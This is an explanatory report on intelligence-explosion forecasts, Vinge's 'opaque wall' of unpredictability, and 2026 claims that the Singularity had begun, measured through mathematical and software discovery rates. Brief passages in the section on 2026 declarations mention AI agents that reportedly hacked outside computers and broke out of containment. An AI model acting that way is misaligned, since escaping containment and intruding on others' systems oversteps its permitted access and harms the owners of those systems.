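The forecast of 17 months depends heavily on the ratio of λ to β, which economists call the return to research. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. Researchers often write it as r, but it differs from the exponent r in the growth equation, which equals 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 when λ is larger than β. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, both are about 1.39 because β is almost exactly 1.

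The underlying estimates, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for the return in the three areas. Automated research speeds up if the return is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below. The 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.1, from 0.38 to 2.7 and from 1.07 to 3.2, so the return is clearly above 1 in only one of the three areas.

Measuring the inputs is also hard. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers using the author lists of published papers. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people may have come from chips. The λ value of 1.40 suggests that this happened, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, although duplicated work should make the rate less than double. If λ were 1 and the return stayed at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up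 would come after about 23 months instead of 17, so the forecast does not depend much on λ alone.

The plausible speed-up depends heavily on the return on research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates this return at about 1, because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources companies put into improving them have roughly tripled each year. With a return of exactly 1, fully automated research would get an initial speed-up from the larger workforce but would not keep accelerating. The available data can't reliably distinguish a return of 1 from a return of 1.39.

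Cunningham and colleagues also test whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough for the acceleration to continue without more people or chips. They calculate that each extra point on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as productively with AI, which works out to about 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would have reported working about nine times as productively.

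Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the current loop seems to fall well short of the threshold. But they also find that the gain per point has been rising, so an average over 16 points understates the gain from the latest ones. Chan and colleagues cite this result and expect newer systems to be close to the threshold.

Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, an example of diminishing returns in research. Genewein and colleagues argue that a company could offset this by running 18 times as many artificial researchers, within hours if it took chips away from other work or within weeks if it installed new ones. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the larger workforce would cost no more than the original one after about 15 months.

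This is a good reply for a modest speed-up, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. If chip research ran a thousand times faster and difficulty rose as it has since the 1970s, the workforce would have to grow 18-fold about every two and a half weeks. More chips alone could hardly supply that growth, so the artificial researchers would have to keep getting much better.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

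AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a million times as many ideas but no more chips, most of the ideas might have to wait to be tested. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one, and at zero it can't help at all. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 between labour and computing. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion of AI research.

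Their second model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, so each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so under this model extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training the leading models by the same factor, and companies then train larger models. Learning from small experiments would be a better solution. If researchers could predict the behaviour of a large model from one a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand times as many tests. But a one-off gain of this kind doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's result. To change it, artificial researchers would have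 to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models to large ones. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how computing was divided between research and training, which was for OpenAI in 2024. They assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in the second model, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effects the model is supposed to separate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the assumed ratio.

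The history of AI algorithms gives another reason to doubt that software could improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Some of the most important improvements, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help large models far more than small ones. If most future improvements are like this, better algorithms will bring their full benefit only after companies have added more computing power.

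Cunningham and colleagues also expect uneven progress within AI research, which they call "growth spurts". AI systems may be very good at improving some parts of training and poor at others. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing and AI eliminates almost all the computing needed for one of them, training becomes only twice as efficient. Amdahl's law applies here too, but to the amount of computing instead of time. The acceleration then stalls until AI learns to improve the other step.

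### Insight, teamwork and the novelty bottleneck

The 10% in Liang's version of Amdahl's law is judgement. Liang models a task as a long series of decisions, some routine and some so new that the AI can't infer what people want. A person has to make the new decisions and check the rest. Even if only 1% of the decisions are new, a task twice as large eventually takes about twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. Adding more AI systems doesn't help, because each new insight builds on the one before.

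Liang's main evidence is a 2025 trial in which AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster. In a follow-up the next year, many programmers refused to work without AI, which made the results unreliable.

The objection is strong as long as people supply the insight. Liang accepts that AI systems could escape the bottleneck if they learned during a task, as people do, and the model excludes systems with goals of their own. AI systems are also getting better at this kind of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time.

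A chain of insights has to happen in order, but an AI system could work through it faster than humans do. Liang agrees that a system that thinks a hundred times faster could do a year of such work in a few days. In Amdahl's formula, this work therefore belongs to the part that goes s times faster, not to the fixed share q. Only the experiments between insights stay slow.

Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper version of the same worry, an "abstraction barrier". AI systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already worked out. They argue that a model trained on everything written before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If discovering new concepts requires long contact with the physical world, AI can advance only as fast as experiments allow. They reply that large groups of AI systems might still go far beyond human abilities even if each one stayed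 within human concepts, and that systems could learn new concepts by interacting with the world directly; in both cases, research would still have to wait for experiments.

Standard models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. Trammell objects that there are only so many useful things to do at once, and that researchers beyond that number repeat one another's work. The speed-up then depends on how quickly people and AI systems find ways to divide up research, such as better simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these methods improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve much more slowly, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising forever.

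In reply, Trammell notes that artificial researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every result immediately. But this is a large one-time gain, and identical researchers share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks current data can't show when it will happen.

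### From AI research to science as a whole

Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up other research equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The feedback loop in AI research requires only the narrow kind. AI systems could therefore improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of mathematics and programming, while medicine and manufacturing advance much more slowly.

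The training data could have the same effect. In mathematics and coding, AI systems can make their own attempts and learn immediately which ones worked. In biology, the feedback often has to come from a laboratory. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems better than people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

The reverse is also possible, since AI systems that became ten times as good at choosing experiments would help every science. But the size of this effect varies by field, and the 17-month forecast does not cover it.

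### What would a thousandfold take?

The best-argued case is for a speed-up of around ten times. AI research would speed up this much if the return to research is around 1.4 and chips don't hold it back, and science as a whole would if about 90% of the work can go much faster. None of these conditions is certain. In August 2025, before most of the recent progress, a group of experts put the chance of even a threefold acceleration in AI's effective computing by 2029 at 20%, and skilled forecasters put it at 8%. A hundredfold speed-up is plausible in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking. None of these authors argues for a thousandfold speed-up across science.

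For a field to finish its work a thousand times faster, unavoidable waits would have to make up less than 0.1% of the time that work takes today. If they made up 0.05%, the rest of the work would have to go 2,000 times faster. In AI research, a three-month training run would have to shrink to about two hours or cease to matter. Because many steps depend on earlier ones, adding researchers would not be enough, and each researcher would have to think far faster too. The artificial researchers would also have to improve quickly enough to make up for the easy ideas running out. A thousandfold speed-up violates no known law of physics, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that it doesn't require rounds of improvement to shrink towards zero length.

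Mathematics could come closest to a thousandfold speed-up, since it involves almost no waiting for physical processes. Medicine would need either a simulation of the human body good enough to replace trials or a vast number of trials at once, and there are not enough patients to run a thousand times as many trials.

When fields speed up by such different amounts, the multiplier for science as a whole depends on how their contributions combine. Suppose half of all research ran a thousand times faster and the other half ten times faster. If the findings add up, the average multiplier is 505. If progress needs equal amounts of both kinds of research, one after the other, the multiplier is about 20.

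## Does the future become unpredictable only if growth is unlimited?

The future might become impossible to predict even if discovery levels off at ten or a thousand times human speed. Vinge described an "opaque wall" across the future. His argument doesn't require growth to become infinite, though readers easily suppose it does because the word "singularity" suggests infinity.

In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, Kelly (1995) described a singularity to Vinge as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite, and asked what that meant for culture. Vinge replied, without mentioning functions, that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to machines smarter than any human. He said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

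Vinge liked to illustrate this unpredictability with Mark Twain and a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain it to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. The goldfish fails because its mind is so much weaker than ours, not because human progress is fast. It would understand just as little of a society that had invented nothing for a thousand years.

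In Finney and colleagues' 1998 mailing-list debate, Vinge applied his low opinion of mere speed to "uploads", human minds that run on computers. He wrote that if engineers only made uploads faster, they would not become much greater within themselves, though outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity.

Infinite growth doesn't guarantee unpredictability either. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games. Perfect play is easy to learn, so computers there could become infinitely fast without playing any better. Every game between two perfect players would be a draw, which a child could predict. Unpredictability and infinite growth are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

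### Bostrom, Hanson and Nielsen on the wall

Before 1998, the objection Vinge heard most often was that nobody could build a mind equal to a human's. The commentators Hanson recruited that year mostly accepted that such a mind was possible, but disputed Vinge's claim that the future after the Singularity is unpredictable.

Bostrom had listed unpredictability as one of three possible meanings of "Singularity", but he thought it unfortunate that anyone had made such a strong claim part of the definition. Anyone who believed the future was unpredictable would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

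He then offered some forecasts. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economics. A forecaster might predict much more from a superintelligence's goals, because its builders can influence what it values, and a powerful enough mind will rearrange the world to suit its values. The forecaster could therefore list the values that the builders are likely to have and work out what kind of world each would lead to.

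Bostrom saw two difficulties with this method. The builders might mistakenly create a mind with values they never intended, such as a wish to turn the universe into park benches. Even someone who knew the mind's values might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter best satisfies them. The first difficulty looks more serious now than it did in 1998, because AI developers still can't reliably give their systems the goals they intend.

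Hanson disputed the goldfish analogy. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and can reason about kinds of mind very different from their own. His example was the quantum computer, about which researchers had learned a great deal after only a few years of serious study. One person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already manage systems that no member fully understands. Hanson saw no sharp horizon, and wrote that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

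Sullivan made a similar argument from computer science. A wristwatch can't do what a computer does, but a small computer and a large one differ only in speed and memory, and he thought people and superhuman minds would differ in the same way. He allowed that some ideas might be too big for a human memory to hold, but this exception could cover many ideas. His small computer had 4 kilobytes of memory and his large one 16 megabytes, about four thousand times as much, and few programs written for the large one would be of any use on the small one.

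Finney accepted that we might be like insects to superhuman minds and asked what insects can predict. A butterfly doesn't know why a person is holding a net, but it treats large animals as threats, and that is correct often enough to keep it alive. Lice and cockroaches benefit greatly from humans. People might likewise learn some simple and useful facts about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

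The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" means. Few predictions are certain. To predict something is to give some outcomes higher probabilities than others, as people could before the 1996 US presidential election, when Bill Clinton was the strong favourite. By that standard, he thought it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since known limits already rule many futures out:

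- Under special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible.
- No device can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists proved this in 1982 from facts they had known since the 1920s, so people can discover limits on future technology without discovering new physics.
- Some computing problems, such as one called Succinct Circuit Value, have solutions in principle, but no ordinary computer can find them efficiently.

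Nielsen admitted that limits like these are not the most interesting thing to know about the future. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which is difficult even for one's own society.

Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity, any goal that a human could state and objectively check might be attainable, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that human-level minds can understand higher ones in general terms, a view he had come to find more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with everything beneath it supplying extraordinarily good intuition. He revised his claim to say that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances,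 though he still intuitively favoured the stronger version.

Hanson replied that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. They still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now are hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which would be an enormous but finite speed-up.

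Vinge later put this more strongly, telling the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the Singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

### What survives of the wall

Vinge's case is stronger than these replies suggest. In the 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim of the "Event Horizon" school with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Someone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. In the same way, nobody can predict exactly what a much smarter mind will do without being about as smart.

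The strong claim, that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, doesn't follow. An ordinary player facing Deep Blue could not have predicted its moves but could confidently have predicted losing. However, that prediction depends on knowing that Deep Blue's goal was to win. If people don't know a superhuman mind's goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them, but not what the outcome will be.

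This argument doesn't refute Bostrom's and Nielsen's forecasts, but the forecasts are coarse. We can use the speed of light to calculate the soonest a superintelligence could reach another star, but not to predict whether anyone will still live in Paris, which is closer to what people want to know when they ask about the future.

In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky gave another reason for pessimism. People forecast social change by taking the world they know and changing one thing. That familiar background comes from evolution, the physics of everyday objects and the limits of human minds. He expected superintelligence to eliminate all of it, so a forecaster would have to justify every assumption from scratch, as if explaining the world to a machine that knew nothing.

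This probably goes too far, since resources would still be limited and rivals might still compete for them. But it explains why a long record of successful forecasts about human societies would be poor evidence that the next forecast will succeed. That is enough to support the Event Horizon school's weaker core claim, that smarter minds will make the future stranger than most science fiction.

Unpredictability does not require infinite intelligence. Deep Blue was far from perfect at chess, but its opponents still could not predict its moves.

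### How far ahead is a week?

When progress is faster, people can't predict as many years ahead, even if machines are no smarter than people. Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Re: The Singularity* that prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks, from any starting date. This ordinary difficulty is enough to create a prediction horizon that gets closer as change speeds up, without the belief in a Singularity that makes one particular date special.

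Suppose a forecaster can usefully foresee twenty years of ordinary progress. If the whole process of discovery runs m times faster, that progress takes 20/m calendar years.

| Multiplier | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years |
| 10 | 2 years |
| 100 | 73 days |
| 1,000 | about a week |
| 1,000,000 | about 10 minutes |

The forecaster foresees the same amount of progress in every row. Similarly, a driver who can see a hundred metres ahead in fog can see that far at any speed, but has much less time to react at 100 kilometres an hour than at 10.

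The multiplier might also rise during the forecast period. If it is 1 today and doubles every year, twenty years of ordinary progress will take 3.9 years. A forecaster who failed to notice the acceleration would still expect that progress to take twenty.

On a curve that goes to infinity, the horizon shrinks to zero. In the earlier example with r = 2, capability becomes infinite at year 20. If progress is measured in years at the starting pace, the horizon is d²/(20 + d) years when d years remain before infinity. It is ten years at the start, three years and four months at the halfway point, and about 17 days when one year remains. When research passes a thousand times its starting speed, the horizon is about a week, the same as at a steady thousandfold speed-up. It would stay at a week for as long as a steady speed-up lasted, but on this curve it keeps shrinking toward zero as year 20 approaches.

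Even then, the forecaster can never predict everything up to the date when growth becomes infinite, because an infinite amount of progress happens first. The equation may give that date exactly, but it doesn't describe any of the discoveries made before it.

The twenty-year figure is only illustrative, and forecasters might improve. If AI systems could foresee forty years of ordinary progress, a thousandfold speedup would shorten that horizon to about two weeks. The dates of some events also don't depend on the pace of discovery. Astronomers would still know the dates of eclipses centuries ahead, and Americans would still know when the next presidential election was due. But four thousand years of ordinary progress would occur between elections, so knowing the date would barely help them predict the world in which they would vote.

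### Understanding a discovery after someone has made it

Twain could not have predicted the twenty-first century, but Vinge thought Twain would soon have understood it. People can likewise understand research they could not have predicted. A reader can follow a proof without having been able to predict it, for example, because anyone who could predict it line by line would already have the proof. The forecaster who can predict only a week ahead might therefore still understand each discovery, given enough time to study it.

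Hutter's paper shows that the answer depends on the observer. He imagines a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster, and compares what its members see with what ordinary humans outside see. For a while, the outsiders can record what happens and play it back in slow motion, but they fall further behind. At a thousandfold speed-up, someone who spent a year watching the recording slowed to human speed would see less than its first nine hours, and would be 999 years behind in the society's history.

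Hutter expects that the recording equipment will later fall behind, and outsiders will be able to measure only crude statistical properties such as heat. The society might eventually look like random noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. The insiders could slow down and send explanations at a rate a human brain can absorb, but he thinks intelligent conversation would soon become impossible. If the insiders ran a thousand times faster, an outsider's one-minute pause before answering would feel to an insider like nearly 17 hours.

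If the insiders' surroundings speed up exactly as much as their thoughts do, a day feels as long to them as before, and they may notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. This would be true even if their speed went to infinity. They would then experience an endless future within a finite stretch of outside time, but no moment of it would seem special to them, and their prediction horizon would still be twenty years by their own clocks.

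Hutter defines a singularity as infinite change in finite time, but in his account outsiders lose track of the insiders at a finite speed. What they lose also depends on whether the insiders are smarter or only faster. If human intelligence were already close to the highest possible level, outsiders could understand a slowed-down recording of the insiders for as long as they could make one. Hutter doubts that human intelligence is that close to the limit, but he can't rule it out.

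If the society instead grew by adding minds that ran at ordinary human speed, an outsider could follow any one of them in real time. The outsider would miss most of what happened only because there was too much to follow.

People might escape the problem by joining the insiders who take part in the change. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalled using the word "singularity" at an AI conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word. He said that anyone who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and that he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge conceded that his claim about unintelligibility "may be a moot point" if people become smarter along the way. Hutter is less hopeful that people could take part and stay human. In his view, only the artificial part of a brain with artificial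 additions could keep growing, and the biological part would eventually be superfluous.

In 2026, mathematicians experienced a mild version of the outsiders' position. On September 8, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

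The declaration describes how mathematicians used to give talks about a famous proof, argue over it and simplify it, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. Some of the ideas became tools for everyone decades or centuries later. These processes "invariably take time" and depend on people talking to one another. The medallists fear that AI companies will mass-produce true-or-false answers faster than anyone can turn them into understanding, though they also think AI could speed up genuine study.

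The medallists are complaining about the pace of new results. They write as though mathematicians could absorb these results if they had the time and were willing to do the work. Vinge's wall is different because it is a limit on comprehension, like the one that keeps a goldfish from ever understanding the Navier–Stokes equations.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to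 interpret an AI system's output, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a defect.

Nguyen is right that understanding can belong to a group, as Hanson also argued in 1998. But mathematicians spent decades on that classification. If AI systems produced work of that size every few weeks, there would not be enough groups of mathematicians to understand it all, and mathematicians would have to rely on machines to explain the results as well as find them.

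## Has the Singularity already happened under either definition?

Several prominent people declared during 2026 that the Singularity had begun or was close. None of them named a multiple of human speed or claimed that progress would become infinite, so their statements don't fit either definition neatly.

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, made the weakest claim. In May he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Hassabis saw the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the singularity. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on July 22. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems.

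Three days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted by Axios). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, adds that Altman doesn't expect it to mean the end of the world. Altman had been more careful in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which Shivam cites. The essay describes a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is Good's feedback loop with people still doing part of the work. It distinguishes this from an AI system that updates its own code without help.

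On September 15, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Scott Aaronson wrote that the Singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He still unloads his own dishwasher, for example, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

His test is to imagine sending the recent news back twenty years and ask whether he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of a Singularity. He thinks he would have. In 2006, he and his most sceptical colleagues would have named two warning signs, both of which have now happened: AI agents that break out of containment and hack websites, and AI solutions to the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

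The test makes it harder for sceptics to keep raising their standards, but it measures surprise instead of speed. A single astonishing year followed by decades of stagnation would pass the test but satisfy neither definition.

### Replies from Marcus, Russell and Bostrom

The psychologist Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the people making these declarations "has actually defined what they mean", and that Altman's 2025 essay never defines the Singularity either. He also notes that Musk made a similar declaration in January.

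Marcus's own standard is a system that can do anything a human expert can do, and much more. He called the idea that AI had reached this point "laughable". He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten tasks to test whether AI matches the best human experts, including writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries. These tasks test how broad an AI system's abilities are, and machines could still write mediocre films even if research ran a thousand times faster.

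Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the claim. Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, objected, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Under the bounded definition, sufficiently rapid progress is the Singularity, so he and a supporter of that definition could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to call it that.

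The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Bostrom comparing the moment to falling into a black hole, where someone who crosses the event horizon notices no change but can never return. He saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning from experience. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) similarly objects that AI can't yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

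If Bostrom is right about the horizon, people can't tell from how life feels whether they have crossed it. Under the bounded definition, anyone can instead compare the rate of discovery before and after.

Russell, Yampolskiy and Bostrom replied to Altman in July, before the Navier–Stokes solution, the October release of 372 results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Those results don't answer Bostrom's objection, since a system can prove a great theorem and retain nothing from the experience. But they are a good reason to work out how fast mathematics is now advancing.

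### Mathematics at seventy times the old rate

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best figures. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

Resolving 32 problems in half a year is a rate of 64 a year. Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 in the earlier 34-year period, so the baseline is at most 31 in 34 years, or 0.91 a year, and the multiplier is at least 70. Measured against the best earlier year instead of the average, the multiplier is 16.

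By this count, those six months brought at least 35 years of progress on famous problems. That is well short of a thousandfold speed-up, which would require people to have resolved at most two of the problems in 34 years. But it easily passes the lower threshold of a tenfold speed-up, which is based on how fast people learn.

The baseline, an average that goes back to 1992, may be lower than what people would achieve today without AI, because the number of mathematicians has grown. If people alone would now resolve two such problems a year, the multiplier falls to 32.

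The Riemann hypothesis shows how hard it is to know how much sooner AI solved a problem than people would have. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes substantive gaps in Masullo's draft. If he can fill them, people were already close to solving the most famous problem on the list, and AI brought the solution forward by only a short time. That would change one of the 32 entries, but nobody can run the same check on most of the others.

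There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Everyone who had tried to resolve the problems still open in 2026 had failed, often over decades, so people would probably have taken longer to resolve these problems than the average suggests.

### What happens when the list runs out?

At most 68 of the 100 problems are still open. At 64 solutions a year, all of them would be solved in less than 13 months. The multiplier would then drop to zero, even if AI systems had become far better at mathematics.

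A list of 100 problems is also too short to show a thousandfold speed-up. At a thousand times a baseline of 0.91 problems a year, mathematicians and AI systems would resolve all 100 in 40 days. Even if they resolved the whole list within one year, the multiplier for that year would be only about 110.

*Q* (2026), an August survey of discovery rates in several fields, quotes a prediction by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that shows the same problem on a larger scale. He expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have solved about 99% of the questions then open. Had that happened, 2026 would have been the most productive year in the history of mathematics, and the count for 2027 would have been close to zero.

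New problems could refill the list, but good ones are scarce. Tao (2026) compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but solving most of these would teach mathematicians nothing. Defector's essay adds that mathematicians used to come up with good new conjectures while struggling with old ones. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers have stopped putting open conjectures at the end of their papers, for fear that bots will scrape them.

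Fame also distorts the count, because AI companies target famous problems. Aaronson estimates that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, or very roughly $100 to $1,000, so extra spending on a few famous problems can't be the whole explanation.

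The October release also included less famous problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. About 90 of the results concern problems on a "top 500" list that AI systems had drawn up. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company has not published data on the problems its model failed to solve. Data on those failures would help show whether AI is speeding up mathematics generally or only the parts that suit it.

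The figures don't support the plausible suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, where a single case disproves a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372, also about a fifth.

Mathematics involves more than solving problems, however. Tao told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The count of solved problems rose by one that day, but mathematicians will need months to learn what new ideas the proof contains.

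Other lists give very different multipliers. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, of which people resolved 13 between 2019 and 2025. *Q* counts three more resolutions in roughly the next eight months, one of them covering only half of a problem. That is about two and a half times the earlier rate, though this count predates the autumn's results.

Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, is at the other extreme. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports 2,616 solutions within about five days of the site's launch on November 26. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős changed status from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025. The first rate is about 2,900 times the second, which would mean that a Singularity, defined as a fixed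 multiple of human speed, happened over Thanksgiving weekend.

That comparison shouldn't be taken seriously, because many of the 2,616 problems came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and some solutions were already known or answered a question that had been mistranslated into Lean. But both figures count solved mathematical problems, so the bounded definition gives a sensible answer only if people agree in advance which problems count and how much weight each gets.

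### Software flaws, chess programs and AI research

The multipliers are mostly smaller outside mathematics. *Q* compares discovery in 2026 with earlier rates in several fields. The table combines its figures with djbinder's count, with part-year totals adjusted to a full year.

| What people counted | Compared with | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most-discussed mathematical problems, six months of 2026 | 1992–2025 average | at least 70 |
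| Security flaws in OpenSSL, to August 2026 | 2025 | 11 |
| Security flaws in cURL, to June 2026 | 2025 | 8 |
| Security flaws in Firefox, to August 2026 | 2025 | 2.8 |
| Security flaws in Microsoft products, to August 2026 | 2025 | 2.5 |
| Combinatorics preprints, July 2026 | 2025 monthly average | 2 |
| Flaws that attackers exploited, first half of 2026 | previous six months | 1.1 |
| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | rate since 2013 | no clear change |

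These aren't strict multiples of human speed, because some researchers already used AI in 2025. They also count minor flaws the same as serious ones. Twelve of the 15 cURL flaws that *Q* links to AI were in the lowest severity category. The number of flaws that attackers exploited rose much less than the number found, though exploitation often comes months or years after discovery.

The rate at which people find new optimisations, such as faster algorithms, had shown no clear acceleration by August. Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI, was one of the clearest cases. Its exponent measures how the work grows for very large tables of numbers, and the six improvements after 2010 lowered the best proved value by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model then lowered it to 2.25 in October, a step about fifty times as large as the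 previous six combined. This is an enormous theoretical advance, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he thinks that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics helps the rest of science. He has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 papers, they could do new things with them, some of practical value, though any such effect is still in the future.

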